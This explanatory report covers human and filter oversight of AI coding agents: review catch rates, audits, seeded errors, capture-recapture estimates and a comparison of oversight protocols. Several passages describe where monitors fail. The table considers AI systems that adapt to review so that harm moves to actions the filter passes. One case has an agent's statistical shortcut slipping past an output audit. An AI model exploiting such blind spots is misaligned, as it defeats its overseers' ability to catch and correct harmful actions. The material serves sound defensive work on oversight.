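Sending people fewer actions helps only if they then catch a larger share of the harmful ones. In the experiment, testers blocked 137 of the 937 commands that the filter also blocked, or 14.6%. If the company's reviewers did no better and released every flagged action that looked fine to them, they would stop 2.6 of the 20 harmful actions, about as many as the person who read everything. The filter would have stopped 18 by itself, so letting careless reviewers overrule it can undo most of its protection. If the reviewers caught 60% of the harmful actions the filter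 flagged, they would stop 11, and at 90% they would stop 16.

There are good reasons to expect a catch rate above 14.6% for flagged commands. The testers didn't know which commands the filter had flagged, and 28 hours for 217 actions allows nearly eight minutes each. The airport experiments also suggest that people miss fewer targets at 8% prevalence than at 0.2%. But 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms, and radiologists who had to dismiss almost all of a computer's marks gained little from them. Anthropic's experiment didn't test people on flagged commands, so the actual rate is unknown.

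The 2026 guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that, in a 2025 experiment, escalating selected cases raised the catch rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The agents in that experiment were misbehaving covertly, so the gain may differ for ordinary mistakes.

A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* shows how reviewing fewer actions could let fewer dangerous ones through. Its simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. When she reviewed all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when she reviewed only 64% of the actions, counting the dangerous ones she never saw. The benefit follows directly from the assumed rate of fatigue, which isn't based on measurements of real reviewers.

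### Auditing the unflagged actions

The filter missed two harmful actions, which are somewhere among the 9,783 it did not flag. A random audit of 300 of these would contain 0.07 of the harmful actions on average, so about 14 audits in 15 would include none. A clean audit is also weak evidence that the filter works. Even if the auditor makes no mistakes, finding nothing in 300 actions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a harmful share of up to 1%, or nearly 100 of the unflagged actions. The company would have to audit about 2,900 actions to have an even chance of including at least one of the two.

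Random audits are better at revealing a filter that has broken down. If 200 harmful actions were getting past it, a random sample of 300 actions would contain about six of them.

The company can also focus its audit on the actions that would do the most damage. Suppose 500 of the unflagged actions delete data or affect live systems, and half of the filter's misses are among them. Auditing 300 of those 500 would find 0.66 harmful actions on average, ten times as many as the random audit. But it wouldn't measure how many harmful actions the filter missed among the other 9,283, so a small random sample is still worth keeping.

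### Estimating the catch rate from seeded errors

Real harmful actions are so rare that misses are much easier to measure with seeded errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%. At those rates, reviewers could catch anywhere from 6 to 14 of the 18 harmful actions that the filter flags. Narrowing the interval to about ten points on either side of the estimate takes more than 90 seeded errors.

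If the company plants errors among the flagged actions, it measures only how well the reviewers catch them. To measure the whole protocol, it can plant them in the original queue. Of 100 errors planted there, the filter might flag 89 and the reviewers might catch 53 of those, for an overall catch rate of 53%.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that AI companies report this kind of end-to-end figure to governments. They point out that US clinical laboratories already have to process test samples, whose known results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples. Several of the researchers work at Apollo Research, which has tested filters at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way, but the researchers know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those filters. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate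 its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Say reviewers find 12 of the 20 seeded errors, or 60%, and 9 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, there were about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, and 6 remain. Critics objected that seeded errors are much easier to find. If reviewers catch only 40% of the real ones, there were 22 or 23, and 13 or 14 remain.

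Asking reviewers how much they think they missed would take less work. Briand and colleagues cite a study of software inspections where these guesses had a median error of zero, so overestimates and underestimates balanced out. But Dissanayake and colleagues found that people were highly confident in AI-written programs that still contained a defect, so a company would have to check the guesses against known errors before relying on them.

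### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Another method, *capture-recapture*, needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the animals they catch later are already marked. In review, two people check the same items separately, and the problems both find correspond to the marked animals that are caught again.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second person found 6 of the first person's 12, which suggests that she catches about half of all problems. Her 10 would then be half of the total, so the estimate is

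12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, so about 4 remain. Chapman's correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, giving an estimated total of 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 = 19.4.

Both calculations assume the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. Suppose there are really 30 problems, and 10 of them look harmless to everyone. The reviewers could still find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with 6 in common, and would get the same estimate of 20. They would believe 4 problems remained when the number was 14. They couldn't detect the 10 harmless-looking problems from their counts, because neither reviewer found any of them.

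Anthropic's experiment had a known total of 1,053 dangerous commands, so its results can be used to check the capture-recapture method. Testers blocked 143 of the commands, the filter blocked 937, and both blocked 137, which gives an estimated total of 143 × 937 / 137 = 978. The method is meant to estimate how many commands were missed, and that estimate was much further off than the total. The testers and the filter together blocked 943, so the method predicts 35 misses, but there were 110.

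Shared blind spots also reduce the benefit of a second reader. If two people each catch 60% of problems and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If instead a quarter of the problems look harmless to both, and each person independently catches 80% of the rest, each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch 72%. The second reader then adds 12 percentage points instead of 24.

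### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to decide whether to inspect a document again. Briand and colleagues tested it on eight versions of requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each version contained between 15 and 29 known defects, and NASA professionals had inspected them separately. With two inspectors, the standard formula typically underestimated the total by 45%. If the estimate of 20 problems were also 45% too low, there would be 36 problems, and 20 would remain instead of 4.

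None of the methods tested was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the methods that worked best allowed for some defects being harder to find than others. Scaling up the estimates from two inspectors to correct for past errors didn't work either, because it made some estimates far too high and left others too low.

The estimates can also be too high. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used the real defects in students' requirements documents, found that the estimated totals were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. Estimates are also too high when reviewers specialise. If one person checks for leaked passwords and another for deleted files, they'll find few of the same problems even if they miss very little. Giving reviewers different things to look for is a sensible way to reduce shared blind spots, but it inflates the estimate.

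A rough estimate can still help a team decide whether to review again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections by two people and found that Chapman's version led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. For a queue of agent actions, it seems reasonable to treat a high estimate as a reason for another review, but not a low one as proof that few problems remain.

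### Auditing, live monitoring and steering in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research on human oversight consists of controlled tests with artificial checking tasks. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh instead observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish between auditing an agent's finished work, monitoring the agent as it works, and steering it by setting its instructions and limits in advance.

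Auditing only the output can miss a serious fault. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they traced the agent's steps. But tracing steps takes a long time. Passi and Singh mention another system whose agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

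Live monitoring is harder still because the work keeps changing while people try to understand it. The laboratory's lead researcher used a simple plot as a shortcut. A walking fly's left and right legs move alternately, so if the two lines on the plot don't alternate, something has gone wrong with the data. The check takes seconds but reveals only some faults. For example, if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, the plot still looks plausible.

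Contradictions in an agent's own records could provide more such cues. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI model analysed 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Software that showed reviewers these contradictions could spare them from reading most of the log, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this with people.

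Steering reduces the number of harmful actions that reach the queue. If limits on what the agents may do prevent ten of the 20 harmful actions, no one has to review those ten. That is nearly as many as reviewers with a 60% catch rate would stop among the flagged actions. But someone has to foresee which actions to forbid. The laboratory's researchers also disagreed about how much to tell an agent. Short instructions left the agent more room for mistakes, but detailed ones required people to do much of the thinking themselves.

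Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Otherwise, reviewers may take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, so it illustrates how oversight fails but can't show how often.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest. At that ratio, reviewers at the imaginary company would read one flagged action every nine weeks.

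Reviewers also have to act in time. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. A sudden increase in flags would lengthen such delays. At 50 records a week, people would need almost two years to get through 5,000 extra ones.

### The protocols side by side

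The table compares the main review protocols, including several that earlier experiments tested on other tasks. The last column is about an AI system that adapts to review, either deliberately or through training on reviewers' approvals. Most entries in that column are inferences, because hardly anyone has tested these protocols against such a system.

| Protocol | Attention failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Cost | If the AI adapts |
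|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | None | Good evidence that it works poorly | 10,000 readings | Gets worse as harmful actions come to look routine |
| Filter, then people | Low-prevalence effect, fatigue | Good for the filter, little for the people behind it | About 217 readings | Weakens if harm shifts to actions the filter passes |
| Seeded errors | Low-prevalence effect | Moderate for making people more willing to report, weak for catching more real faults | Preparing and removing the errors | Works if the company keeps adding new kinds of error |
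| Second independent reader | Random misses | Good in breast screening | Twice the reading | Fails where both readers have the same blind spot |
| Checklist | Inattentional blindness | Moderate in simple searches, weak in medicine | More time per item | Fails for faults that aren't on the list |
| Marked differences | Change blindness | Indirect | Low for small edits | Works if separate software limits and marks the edits |
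| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Automation bias | Mixed | One extra judgment per item | Helps if someone tracks disagreements |
| Breaks and short shifts | Vigilance decrement | Good in the laboratory, unclear at work | Extra staff time | Still helps alertness, but not with faults that look harmless |
| Random audit of unflagged actions | None directly | Follows from sampling arithmetic | 300 readings | Works, but rarely finds anything |
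| Enforced limits on actions | Reduces the need for attention | Indirect | Agents can do fewer tasks | Works for whatever the limits cover |

Adaptation is a particular problem when the company also uses a measurement to improve its system. If developers train the agents or the filter on the seeded errors, a better score may only mean that the system has learned those errors. To address this, Anthropic and Apollo Research kept some test attacks hidden from Anthropic. Apollo planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened its filter, Apollo retested it on the hidden attacks. The filter caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

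An employer can give reviewers some seeded errors for practice and keep others secret to measure their performance. It would have to replace the secret errors regularly, since reviewers who have seen one may recognise it the next time.
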